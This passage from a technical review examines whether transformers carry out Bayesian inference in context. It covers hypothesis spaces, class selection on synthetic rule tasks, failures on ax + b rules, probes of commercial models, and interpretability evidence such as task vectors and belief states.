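The researchers turned this into a formula with three adjustable numbers, which mixes the two strategies' forecasts according to their posterior probabilities. It predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions the researchers hadn't used to fit it. The formula doesn't rely on the networks' weights, so it describes their behaviour but doesn't show that both strategies exist side by side inside them.

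Raventós and colleagues describe a threshold beyond which further training favours generalising. But if the advantage of memorising keeps accumulating, as Wurgaft and colleagues propose, even networks above the threshold might start to memorise after very long training. Raventós and colleagues saw no such reversal above the threshold in small networks trained for up to two million steps, though this doesn't rule out a later one.

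### Where the space of hypotheses ends

These experiments suggest that a network's space of hypotheses can be larger than its list of training tasks and still have limits. A network trained on enough sets of weights could handle new sets from the same distribution. But training on lines and waves didn't teach a network to add the two together.

Inside the space, a change in how common the tasks are does limited damage. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove this for regression problems of mixed difficulty. They show that a large enough transformer with enough training data learns as fast as possible at each level of difficulty, without being told the level. Their bound on the error for a new mix of tasks is

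4R √((χ² + 1) E) + 2B.

Here R is the largest value the functions can take, E measures how far the network falls short of the ideal Bayesian on the training mix, and B is the ideal Bayesian's own error on the new tasks. χ² measures how much the mix differs between training and test. If hard tasks made up 1% of training and the test contains only hard tasks, χ² + 1 is 100, so the first term is ten times as large as it would be with no change. Better training can offset this by reducing E. If the test tasks never occurred in training, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

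The limits also depend on which rule a network learns when several fit all its training data. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, analysed a one-layer transformer trained on a copying task. When a trigger appeared for the second time in a sequence, the network had to repeat the symbol that had followed it the first time. In training, the filler before the first trigger was always as long as the filler between the symbol and the second trigger. The symbol was therefore always at the midpoint of the sequence, and a network could find it by position without using the trigger.

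Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so they have the same training loss. Kawata and colleagues prove that which one the network learns depends on how varied the filler lengths are. They measure this by dividing the largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ by the sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all lengths, where q(ℓ) is the share of sequences with filler of length ℓ. This ratio is 1 if every sequence has the same length of filler, and about 0.14 if lengths from 10 to 19 are equally common. When the ratio is low enough, the network learns to look for the trigger, which works for any spacing. When it is too high, the network relies on position and fails if the two stretches differ in length. The proof covers a simplified form of training with a single large update to each set of weights, but experiments with ordinary training showed a similar switch.

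Nobody can list the families of hypotheses in a language model's training data, so it is hard to tell whether the right family for a strange prompt is missing from the model's hypothesis space or just has a low prior probability. More examples could help distinguish the two cases. A Bayesian learner that gives the right family a prior probability of one in a million needs only about 20 bits of evidence to make it as probable as its rivals, but if the family is missing, no number of examples will be enough.

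## How closely does selection between classes follow Bayes' rule?

In a small experiment, researchers write the training data, so they know it includes the right class. Dalal and colleagues tested selection between classes directly by training small transformers on sequences from two classes of rules, half from each, and comparing the networks' forecasts with the exact Bayesian ones. For some pairs of classes, the forecasts agreed to within about 0.01 bits. For others, the networks never learned to recognise one of the classes, even though it supplied half of their training data.

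The researchers call this kind of task a "wind tunnel": a formula gives the right forecast, and there are too many possible rules for a network to memorise. Agarwal and colleagues had built earlier wind tunnels with one known class at a time, and their transformers matched the right forecasts to within about 0.001 bits. Dalal and colleagues associate that result with a "simulator", which tracks an unknown parameter within a known class, whereas a "scientist" also has to infer the class. Inferring the class is harder because its probability depends on an average over all its members, and the forecaster is still narrowing down the members while it judges the class.

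### Sixteen symbols and two classes

The basic example is the circle of numbers from 0 to 15 described earlier, where the hidden rule is either "add c" (so "add 3" turns 14 into 1) or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. There are 16 "add c" rules and 16! (about 2 × 10¹³) one-to-one mappings. For each sequence, a program picks one of the two classes with equal probability, then picks a rule from that class at random. It shows the network input-output pairs one at a time and never repeats an input.

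Suppose the first k pairs all fit the same shift. We can work out how probable each class made them:

1. Under "add c", the first output has probability 1/16. That pair determines c, so every later output has probability 1, and the marginal likelihood stays at 1/16.
2. Under an arbitrary mapping, the first output has probability 1/16, the second 1/15 (one output is used up), the third 1/14, and so on down to 1/(17 − k).
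3. Dividing the first by the second gives the Bayes factor for "add c", which is 15 × 14 × … × (17 − k). After one pair there is nothing to multiply, so it is 1.

With even odds at the start, the posterior probability of "add c" is the Bayes factor divided by itself plus one.

| Consistent pairs | Bayes factor | Posterior for "add c" | Forecast for the output that the shift predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
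| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.938 | 0.942 |
| 3 | 210 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 2,730 | 0.9996 | 0.9997 |

The evidence builds up very fast after the first pair. Every "add c" rule is also a one-to-one mapping, so the larger class fits the data just as well, and the smaller class's whole advantage comes from the Occam penalty. Deora and colleagues found this kind of preference for simpler Markov chains. In the wind tunnel, the right strength of the preference is known at every step.

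### Reading a class posterior from a forecast

The network never outputs a probability for a class, only for the next symbol. But the two are linked. Let P be the posterior for "add c" and q the forecast for the output that the shift predicts. After k pairs, 16 − k outputs are unused, and an arbitrary mapping is equally likely to give any of them. So

q = P + (1 − P)/(16 − k).

Solving for P gives

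P = (q − 1/(16 − k)) / (1 − 1/(16 − k)).

If a network gives the predicted output a probability of 0.942 after two pairs, with 14 outputs unused, the formula returns (0.942 − 0.071)/0.929, or about 0.938. The researchers call this value the network's implicit class posterior.

They also compared entropies, which measure how spread out a forecast is. After three consistent pairs, the right forecast has an entropy of 0.056 bits, while a forecaster that only ruled out used outputs would be at 3.7 bits. A network could have the right entropy but be confident about the wrong symbol. The class posterior would reveal that error, so the two measures work better together.

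### Where the networks matched Bayes

On the shift task, a transformer with 2.8 million parameters had an average error of 0.12 bits in entropy and 0.04 in its implicit class posterior. Larger networks did better. When several pairs fitted the shift and the next one didn't, the transformer's predictions spread out again in a single step, as Bayes' rule requires.

The next class was self-inverse mappings, in which the symbols form pairs that swap with each other. There are about two million of these on 16 symbols. An ordinary pair only slightly favors this class over arbitrary mappings, and after two of them the Bayes factor is only 1.23. The evidence is much stronger when an earlier output returns as an input. If 3 went to 9 and the next input is 9, a self-inverse mapping must give 3, while an arbitrary mapping could give any of the 14 unused outputs. An output of 3 therefore multiplies the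 Bayes factor by 14, to 17.2, and raises the posterior from 55% to 95%. After one more ordinary pair and a second confirmation, the odds are 244 to 1.

The small transformer's entropy error here was 0.011 bits, and its class posterior was off by 0.004. The errors were similar (0.009 bits and 0.003) when the symbols' meanings changed with every sequence. That makes sense, because checking whether "9 goes back to 3" doesn't depend on what 9 and 3 stand for.

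In both of these tests, one class contained the other, so a network could assume the special case until something contradicted it. To remove that option, the researchers compared self-inverse mappings with 3-cycles, which split the symbols into groups of three and map each group in a loop (a to b, b to c, c to a). No mapping belongs to both classes. On 12 symbols, the class posterior was off by only about 0.001, but the entropy error rose to 0.077 bits.

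This is good evidence that the networks don't just default to the smaller class. But it is a less demanding test of weighing evidence than it seems, because a network only needs to start near even odds and recognise one decisive clue. After two ordinary pairs that fit both classes, the odds are 10 to 9 in favour of self-inverse mappings, and the first returning input then determines the class with certainty.

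### How much did the networks have to compute?

For the shift task, the right forecast depends on the shift that the first pair implies, whether any later pair has contradicted it, and the number of pairs so far. A network could therefore store the few probabilities in the table above and use the one for the current position, without computing a marginal likelihood for either class.

Dalal and colleagues anticipate the objection that their network is "just counting constraints", and reply that Bayesian model selection reduces to this kind of counting. That is right as an account of the behaviour. But the self-inverse sequences followed a fixed timetable, with an earlier output returning after every two new inputs, so the right class posterior at each position was the same in every sequence as long as the rule held. The researchers say that a random timetable would rule out tricks based on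 position. They also used even odds between the classes throughout, so the results don't show whether networks would learn an uneven prior equally well.

### When the symbols change meaning

The first failure was on the shift task itself. In this version, every sequence gave the symbols new meanings, and a header at the start listed them in their order round the circle. "Add 3" then meant "take the symbol three places further along in the header". The evidence for a shift is exactly as strong as before, so an ideal Bayesian would do equally well. The networks did not, whatever their size. Here are their average entropy errors, in bits:

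| Parameters | Plain numbers | New meanings in every sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| 25 million | 0.008 | 1.20 |
| 152 million | 0.005 | 1.19 |
| 316 million | not reported | 1.17 |

A forecaster that ruled out outputs already used but never considered a shift would have an error of about 1.3 bits on this task. So the networks seem to have learned the larger class and almost nothing about the smaller one. Training the 25-million-parameter network for 500,000 steps instead of 150,000 made no difference, and the failure also occurred with 8, 32 and 64 symbols.

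The networks weren't using the header, since scrambling or removing it didn't change their errors. Yet a transformer trained only to read the header got every answer right within 1,500 steps. Training could also teach the shift alone, but had great difficulty connecting the two skills. A transformer that had to read the header and then apply a shift was right 18.6% of the time after 150,000 steps, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

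As a control, the researchers shuffled the symbols once and kept that labelling for all sequences, and the error fell to 0.009 bits. They conclude that the error depends on whether a symbol keeps its meaning from one sequence to the next. This seems sound, but the control supports it less than it appears to. A transformer's token vectors normally start random, so the model has no initial information that "3" lies between "2" and "4". A fixed relabelling is therefore the same task as plain numbers, and the gap between 0.009 and 0.12 bits must come from differences in training.

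The same goes for another success, on rules of the form "multiply by c" for the numbers 1 to 16, with results wrapping round at 17. The error was 0.03 bits. The researchers count this as a second arithmetic operation, but it is the shift task under a fixed relabelling. Each of the numbers is a power of 3 in this arithmetic (3² is 9, and 3³ is 27, which wraps to 10), and if we relabel each number by its exponent, multiplying becomes adding on a circle of 16. The successes with arithmetic therefore cover only one kind of structure.

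Transformers can sometimes solve problems whose symbols keep changing meaning. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a four-layer transformer on facts such as "kb = i", where each letter stood for an element of a small algebraic group and the letters changed meaning in every sequence. The groups included addition on circles of 3 to 10 numbers. With up to 200 facts in the prompt, the network was nearly perfectly accurate, even on questions whose answer it couldn't copy from an earlier fact. It also handled eight-element groups it hadn't trained on.

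This network relied on relations between facts instead of learning the circle representation that Nanda and colleagues had found in their modular-addition network. For example, it identified an element that leaves others unchanged, or eliminated answers that other facts had used up. Todd and colleagues traced the copying to a single attention head by transplanting its activations between sequences. Their result fits the view that attention is good at matching symbols and bad at looking up what a symbol means before doing arithmetic with it. But it also shows that a network can sometimes solve relabelled arithmetic by treating it as a matching problem, if the prompt contains enough facts.

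### Rules of the form ax + b

The second failure involved symbols with stable meanings. The researchers trained networks on a mixture of arbitrary one-to-one mappings of 17 symbols and rules of the form ax + b, with results wrapping round at 17. There are 16 × 17 = 272 such rules with nonzero a. The 2.8-million-parameter network had an entropy error of 1.11 bits and a class-posterior error of 0.87. A 25-million-parameter network did no better, with errors of 1.12 bits and 0.87 averaged over eight training runs. A network of that size had reached an entropy error of 0.008 bits on shifts.

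Weak evidence can't explain this. Two pairs determine a and b, so the Bayes factor is still 1. A third consistent pair raises it to 15 and a fourth to 210. Shifts reach the same values one pair earlier.

The explanation that Dalal and colleagues offer is that the calculation needs too many steps in a row. To find a shift, the network subtracts once. To find a, it has to divide one difference by another:

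a = (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁),

where the division also wraps round at 17. They describe this as a limit on what gradient descent learns, and they don't claim to have proved that a transformer of this depth can't represent the solution. A related explanation is that no relabelling turns all the rules ax + b into shifts on one circle, so the trick that works for multiplication alone is not available.

They also tried polynomials of degree 2 to 5, and the networks failed on all of them. These results are harder to interpret because many of the polynomials aren't one-to-one. A quadratic on 17 symbols takes only nine different values, so an output has to repeat by the tenth input. A network can then rule out a one-to-one mapping without any algebra. The researchers' Bayesian formula also stops applying at that point, because it covers only data that fit both classes. Rules of the form ax + b don't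 have this problem, so they are the cleanest case.

### Why these failures matter

Yadlowsky and colleagues tested a network on the sum of a line and a wave, a class missing from its training data, so a Bayesian would have failed too. Here the class made up half of the training data. The proof that training favours the posterior predictive implies that a network with the lowest possible loss would recognise the class. The networks fell well short of that.

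Gradient descent didn't find the better solution even though the possible improvement was also large. On ax + b, the networks' log loss was about 1.1 bits per prediction higher than that of the Bayesian forecasts, compared with a difference of 0.024 bits in the coin example.

A class can be in the training data, with a high prior and strong evidence in the prompt, and still be absent from the hypotheses the network can choose among. A network's hypothesis space seems to depend on which hypotheses it has learned to test. A language model could have been trained on thousands of descriptions of a type of rule and still be unable to recognise it from examples in one forward pass.

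### Is it a barrier or a training problem?

Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for a firm barrier at ax + b is incomplete. On the shift task, the network made no progress on choosing between the classes for 80,000 steps and then improved suddenly. Starting with 95% shifts and reducing the share to 50% over the first 30,000 steps made training about five times faster. They didn't try this on ax + b, and they trained those networks for at most 150,000 steps. If the plateau on this harder task is a few times as long, training would have stopped before it ended.

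Some evidence that it is a training problem comes from He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*. They trained transformers on rules of the form z = ax + by, with results wrapping round at 29. The rule ax + b is the special case in which y is always 1. When they trained a six-layer network on at least 256 of the 841 possible rules, it could infer rules it had never met from examples in the prompt. A four-layer network could do it too, and its answers matched the following method:

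1. Find multipliers c₁, c₂ and so on that combine the example inputs into the new input, so that c₁(x₁, y₁) + c₂(x₂, y₂) + … = (x, y).
2. Combine the example outputs with the same multipliers, so that z = c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + ….

This takes about as much arithmetic as finding a and b. But it worked only with carefully arranged training data. Every batch contained each training rule equally often, all the rules shared the same inputs, and He and colleagues chose the rules in related sets of four. When they drew batches at random, as Dalal and colleagues did, the networks didn't learn any of the tasks. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses the same task and a similar arrangement.

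This result makes a difficulty in training look like a more likely cause of the failure than a hard limit on depth. It doesn't contradict the failure, because these networks never had to decide whether a rule had the form ax + by. A next experiment would be to train on ax + b with structured batches and then gradually introduce the arbitrary mappings.

*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (Tao, Doshi and colleagues, 2025) offers weaker support. Its transformers learned to continue sequences in which each number is *a* times the previous one plus *c*, wrapping round at a fixed value. They succeeded with values of *a* and *c* that weren't in the training data. But when the fixed value is 2,048, the last binary digits of the numbers repeat at regular intervals, and the network copies them from one interval earlier. Its accuracy jumps at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. This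 method relies on a long sequence and wouldn't help with a few unordered pairs on 17 symbols.

The researchers suggest that an attention head detects self-inverse rules by matching the current input to an earlier output and retrieving the input paired with that output. They didn't look for such a head in the trained network, switch any heads off, or check whether the network represents both classes. "Bayesian model selection" therefore accurately describes the successful forecasts, but whether it also describes the mechanism behind them is an open question.

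### Probes of commercial models

Dalal and colleagues also gave the self-inverse task to five commercial models. In each prompt, they told the model that f was a one-to-one function on the numbers 0 to 15, listed up to seven pairs such as "f(3) = 9", and asked for another value.

| Model | Class-posterior error | Entropy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-trained network | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.60 |
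| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 1.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The models' forecasts became more certain as pairs accumulated. Their implicit class posteriors moved in the right direction but were far from the correct values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest entropy error of the five models and the largest class-posterior error. It was about as confident as it should have been, but often in an output other than the one the self-inverse rule predicts, and entropy does not measure which output a forecast favors.

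GPT-4o's entropy error is about 55 times that of the purpose-trained network, but this figure is only a rough guide. For the OpenAI models, the researchers had probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly. For the other two models, they estimated each forecast from 20 sampled answers.

A bigger problem is that the prompts never mentioned self-inverse rules, let alone that half of the functions would follow them. Suppose a perfect Bayesian gave such rules a prior of 1%, which seems reasonable for someone told only that f is one-to-one. After the first confirmation, when the Bayes factor is 17.2, its posterior would be 15%, but it would be scored against 95%. After the second, its posterior would be 71% instead of 99.6%. So the errors in the table combine the effects of poor updating and a different prior, and the test can't separate them.

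As described earlier, GPT-4o's accuracy fell close to random guessing when it was told to think step by step. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored close to random guessing in the same mode, at 7.5% and 6.0%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the written reasoning of that period is a poor guide to what models can do now.

### Tests on newer models

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) is the closest thing to a wind tunnel for newer models. It defines a programming language with five instructions and lists all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions. Each program gets a prior weight that halves with every added instruction, much as in Solomonoff induction. In one task, a model sees up to eight input-output pairs from a hidden program, all strings of 0s and 1s, and has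 to predict the output for a new input. In a second task, it has to continue an output one symbol at a time. Because the list of programs is complete, the researchers can calculate the exact posterior predictive.

The best models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly, but the models' probabilities generally matched the exact posterior poorly. The probabilities were scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means the exact posterior and 0.5 is the score for choosing "0", "1" or "end" with equal probability. Of the 46 models whose probabilities were available, 45 scored below 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 86% of the questions correctly but scored 0.33.

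As in the previous test, nobody told the models about the programming language or its prior, so this result is less damning than it sounds. Ozelim and Zenil warn that a score below 0.5 doesn't mean "worse than making no inference", and 39 of the 80 runs they checked predicted the actual continuations better than the reference did. Most of the gap on the continuation task also came from disagreement about when an output ends. Even with that disagreement removed, 69 of 80 runs were further from the posterior than the random typist was.

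Some of their other results depend less on the prior. The examples contain no errors, so under any prior that includes the true program, another example can't lower that program's posterior probability. A Bayesian's best answer can still change from right to wrong while other programs fit the examples, but this should be rare and temporary. The exact reference lost a correct answer once for every nine tasks it newly solved, and it recovered every time. The language models lost a correct answer once for every two they gained. In 24% of the cases where a model had found the right answer at some point, its answer after the eighth example was wrong.

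Each task also had a twin with the 0s and 1s swapped, which is a mild form of relabelling. A forecaster that works with rules should solve both versions or neither, unless its prior treats the two symbols differently. The models' success on one version correlated only weakly (0.29) with their success on the other. Of their wrong answers, 41% were exact copies of an output from the examples. These results suggest that much of what the models did was closer to matching patterns than to weighing programs.

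The models did better with more evidence. On the input-output task, only one of 81 runs beat the random typist across all forecasts, but 25 did on forecasts made after at least seven examples. Most of those 25 were from newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Qwen 3.6. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but their probabilities were no closer to the posterior.

Written reasoning now looks much better than it did in the probes of GPT-4o. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six experiments, and asked models which class a sample belonged to. Models that had to answer immediately often named the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 came close to the exact posterior regardless of how many experimental results they had, and their remaining mistakes were in arithmetic.

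The protein prompts, however, stated every class, its prior probability and the chance of each experimental result, so the models only had to apply Bayes' rule. In the self-inverse task, the model has to think of the class on its own, and neither of the newer studies tests whether reasoning helps with that.

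## Is there anything inside the network that works like a set of candidates?

Forecasts alone can't show whether a network weighs candidates or only counts, so researchers also examine its activations. They can read the activations with a probe, usually a weighted sum like the one that estimated planets' coordinates in the orbit networks. They can also intervene by changing the activations and measuring what happens to the output.

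Only an intervention can show that the network uses what a probe finds. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 80% of the time. The log odds between these two hypotheses are a weighted sum of the numbers of heads and tails, so a probe could read them perfectly from a network that only tracked those counts.

### Beliefs in the residual stream

Reading beliefs from the residual stream goes back to *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), in which Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on hidden Markov models. A belief state is the posterior over the hidden Markov model's states. They illustrate this with a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. After "01", an observer knows that the random bit comes next. After "10", the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The chance that the next symbol is 0 is 50% in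 both contexts, but the belief states are different.

Their main experiment used a process with three hidden states, so each belief is three probabilities that add up to 1, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Over many sequences, the correct beliefs form a fractal. A linear probe of the network's 64-number residual stream recovered this fractal, even on inputs that the researchers hadn't used to fit the probe. When they paired activations with the wrong beliefs, the probe no longer recovered the fractal.

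In a second process, many different beliefs lead to the same next-token forecast. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched distances between forecasts (0.31). The activations therefore held more information than the next-token forecast, although the researchers had to combine all the layers to see it. They ran no interventions, and they say they don't know whether the network uses these beliefs for Bayesian updating.

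Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tried the same idea on text closer to real language. A language model, Gemma 2 2B, wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea nudged its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active one had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise switched to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

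A probe of this transformer identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the process and 12.5% for guessing. The probe predicted the observer's full beliefs with an R² of 0.49. But the R² was still 0.41 on the same documents for a second transformer, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving round the ring. Most of the score therefore seems to come from recognising the current direction in recent words, and only a little from knowing how the directions follow one another. This evidence is also correlational.

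### Mixtures of task vectors

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked more directly for a set of candidates. They trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of tasks, such as three biased dice, three Markov chains or three sets of regression weights. A task vector is a direction in the activations that represents one task. To find it, they averaged the activations at one layer over long sequences from that task and subtracted the average over all tasks.

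They propose that, for three tasks, the residual stream after t tokens is roughly

h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + ν,

where μ is the average activation at that position, θ₁ to θ₃ are the task vectors, and ν depends only on the current token. The weights β₁ to β₃ are never negative and add up to 1. The important claim is that each weight approximately equals the posterior probability of its task, given the tokens so far.

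Suppose a network has learned three coins with a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of heads, all equally common. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, Bayes' rule gives the coins probabilities of 0.04, 0.36 and 0.60. If the task vectors were (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), weighting them by these probabilities would put the task part of the activations at about (−0.89, −0.23). A researcher who measured that point could solve for the three weights.

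The point also contains information that the forecast leaves out. These weights give heads a 67% chance on the next toss, but so would weights of 0.22, 0 and 0.78, which would put the activations at a different point, about (−0.34, −0.78).

The equation fitted well in most layers. At the end of a sequence, the task and the current token explained at least about 92% of the variation in the activations. Earlier in the sequence, the weights closely tracked the exact posterior as evidence accumulated. The fit was worse in the last layers, with an R² of 0.60 and 0.52 in the final two layers of the Markov chain network.

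For dice, a network that stored only its forecast could pass the same test, because the correct forecast is an average of the three dice's probabilities, weighted by the posterior, and so is a mixture of three fixed vectors. The Markov chains are stronger evidence because their forecast also depends on the current symbol. In the first three layers, less than 2% of the variation explained by task and symbol came from an interaction between them, so the task part looked much the same whatever the symbol was. In the last two layers, the interaction accounted for 42% and 51%. This is consistent with a network that first works out which chain it is in and then turns the result into a forecast.

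Yan and colleagues also replaced the task part of the activations with a random mixture of task vectors, then compared the network's forecasts with those of a Bayesian predictor using the same mixture weights. The gap, measured as KL divergence, fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. In regression, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1, which is a less exact match. The intervention failed when they matched the vectors to the wrong tasks or rotated them within the same plane, so the individual vectors matter as well as the plane they lie in.

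This is the best evidence so far that a network can hold weighted candidates and use the weights. The networks were tiny, though, and had only three tasks to choose from.

### Tasks that have no vector

Three task vectors lie in a plane, which has two dimensions. A six-sided die can vary in five independent ways, so most new dice have no counterpart in the plane. Yan and colleagues prove that when new tasks vary in many more ways than the task vectors can, an accurate network has to represent those tasks somewhere else.

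To see where, they trained networks with 90% of the data from three main tasks and the remaining 10% from a varying number of minor tasks. As in the earlier regression experiments, the networks generalised only when there were many minor tasks. When they did generalise, their activations on new tasks were almost at right angles to the plane of the main task vectors.

Almost any two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so this alone isn't strong evidence of a second mechanism. The researchers therefore removed parts of the activations and measured how much of the benefit from context the network lost. In this table, 100% means the network lost the entire benefit, and higher figures mean it did even worse than that.

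| Task | Part removed | Loss on main tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Task-vector plane | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | Second subspace | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | Task-vector plane | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | Second subspace | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | Task-vector plane | 84% | −1% |
| Regression | Second subspace | 3% | 85% |

Removing the second subspace hurt new tasks, which is unsurprising because the researchers found that subspace by optimising on data from minor tasks. The main tasks barely suffered, which is more informative. Removing random directions also had little effect.

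The second subspace encodes statistics of the prompt, such as how often each face of the die has come up. So the same network seems to weigh candidates on familiar tasks and to rely on running statistics, much like the add-one rule, on new ones.

The switch towards generalising depended on how much data each minor task received. When the researchers added tasks but kept that amount fixed, they saw no switch in the range they could test. Widening the network or training it for longer only delayed the switch.

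This account failed for a language of brackets. Each sequence was based on a hidden string of 20 balanced brackets, one of 16,796 possibilities, and a program scattered these brackets, in order, among random digits. A transformer learned to predict the sequences almost perfectly, but its activations encoded the entire series of brackets so far rather than settling into one vector per string. This series explained about 97% of the variation in the activations, while the number of brackets still open explained 16% to 42%.

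The brackets so far determine which strings are still possible, so in one sense there was a set of candidates, but there were no task vectors to mix. The researchers attribute the equation's failure to dependencies of unlimited length, since it still worked for Markov chains in which the next symbol depends on the last ten. Ordinary text also has quotations and clauses that close long after they open, so it is unclear how much of language the equation fits.

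### Set up, eliminate, refine

Agarwal and colleagues describe the process as a series of steps through the layers. Their evidence comes from the earlier wind tunnels, in which transformers learned pairing puzzles and hidden Markov models. In the puzzles, uncertainty about the next output should fall from 4.32 bits when all 20 outputs are possible to 1 bit when two are left. The transformer's uncertainty differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average.

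On the hidden Markov models, the network's average error was 0.000075 bits over the 20 steps it was trained on, 0.0125 bits over 30 steps and 0.029 bits over 50. The error grew smoothly past the training length, so the network had probably learned an update it could repeat rather than a separate answer for each position.

They propose three stages:

1. **Set up the candidates.** The first attention layer gives each symbol its own nearly separate direction. The average overlap between directions was 0.052, compared with 0.082 for random vectors.
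2. **Eliminate.** In the middle layers, attention concentrates more and more on the possibilities that the evidence hasn't ruled out.
3. **Refine.** In the late layers, the activations line up along a curve according to how much uncertainty is left. This curve develops late in training, when the attention patterns have almost stopped changing.

The researchers tested this account with ablations, which switch off part of a network. In the pairing network, removing any single layer increased the error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than any other. They also trained a network with no attention in its top two layers on hidden Markov models. Its error rose from 0.0016 bits over 20 steps to 0.56 bits over 30 and 1.79 over 50.

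Ablations give causal evidence that the network needs a part, but they don't show what the part does. Removing a layer from a six-layer network would probably damage almost any computation. The descriptions of the stages rest mostly on attention patterns and other correlations.

The candidates in the puzzles are the 20 possible outputs, not complete pairings. An LSTM, which has no attention, was off by only 0.009 bits on the puzzles, about the same as a transformer of comparable size (0.007), but it failed on the hidden Markov models, with an error of 0.41 bits. This supports the earlier suspicion that a running record of used outputs is enough to solve the puzzles.

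A clearer example of weights on a list comes from D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*. In their task, each symbol depends on one earlier symbol, which might be one place back, two places back and so on. How often each place matters changes from sequence to sequence, so the network has to infer it. They constructed a three-layer transformer that does so as follows:

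1. For each symbol so far, it works out how likely each place was to have produced it. If the symbol one place back gives the current symbol a 60% chance and the one two places back gives it 20%, their shares are 75% and 25%.
2. It averages these shares over the sequence.
3. It converts the averages into weights, then uses them to mix the forecasts from each place.

This method is provably a first-order approximation to the exact Bayesian answer, which has no simple formula. Transformers trained on the task closely matched the construction in both forecasts and attention patterns. Here the candidates' weights are attention weights, which anyone can inspect. But attention is designed to choose among earlier positions, so the result may be weak evidence about how transformers handle rules such as "add 4".

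### Evidence in a cruder form

A network can also give nearly correct posteriors without storing them in its residual stream. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* examines 45 two-layer networks with 4,051 parameters each. The networks learned about a hidden cause that is either plus or minus and has two visible effects. In one version, each effect has an 80% chance of matching the cause. Seeing one plus effect makes a plus cause 4 times as likely as a minus cause, seeing two makes it 16 times as likely, and a plus and a minus cancel out.

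After the attention step, the researchers found a "belief direction" in the activations that recorded only the sign of the evidence. It pointed towards plus, towards minus or nowhere, and its length was the same for one plus as for two, because the network averaged the evidence instead of adding up the log-odds as Bayes' rule would.

The amount came from the final layer normalisation, which rescales the whole activation vector to a standard size before the output. The vector was shorter after two effects than after one, so rescaling magnified the belief more after two, in effect combining the belief's direction with the number of effects.

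This worked less well in a setting where the network had never been trained to infer the cause from both effects. Its forecasts still leaned in the right direction but weren't confident enough. The vector shrank only 67% as much as it did in familiar settings.

The researchers then pushed the activations along the belief direction. The forecasts for the cause and for the effect that hadn't appeared yet changed together, as Bayes' rule requires. For example, if the cause's chance of being plus rises from 50% to 80%, the second effect's should rise from 50% to 68%. This is strong causal evidence of Bayesian inference, although a single number is enough to represent a choice between only two candidates. The study also shows that probes can mislead, since anyone who looked only at the belief direction would have concluded that the network couldn't tell one clue from two.

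In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort points into two groups from labelled examples in the prompt. The ideal score for a new point is its log-likelihood ratio, the log of how many times more probable the point is under one group than the other.

When the groups had the same centre but different spreads, the network was right 83% of the time, compared with 84% for a classifier that knew the true spreads. Its scores ranked the points almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.98), but their sizes were less accurate (an ordinary correlation of 0.60) because they levelled off when the evidence was strong. Some levelling off is reasonable, since a classifier that has to estimate the spreads should be less confident than one that knows them.

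When the groups had different centres, the network was right 78.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the informed classifier. The correlation with the ideal score was 0.86, and it fell to 0.57 when the researchers shifted the groups much further than in training.

A score that ranks cases correctly is enough to choose the more probable group, provided the cut-off is also right. Averaging forecasts also requires the score's values to be right. Chaudhry and Gadkari also suggest that the outputs of attention heads are combined early, like votes, when the centres differ, and that the network calculates in sequence when the spreads differ. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is correlational.

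### Language models

The oldest causal evidence in real language models concerns single tasks. Roee Hendel and colleagues published the idea of task vectors in 2023, according to *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025). In the basic method, researchers run a model on one question with examples and another without, then subtract the second set of last-token activations from the first. Adding the result to the model's activations on a new question can make it perform the task without examples.

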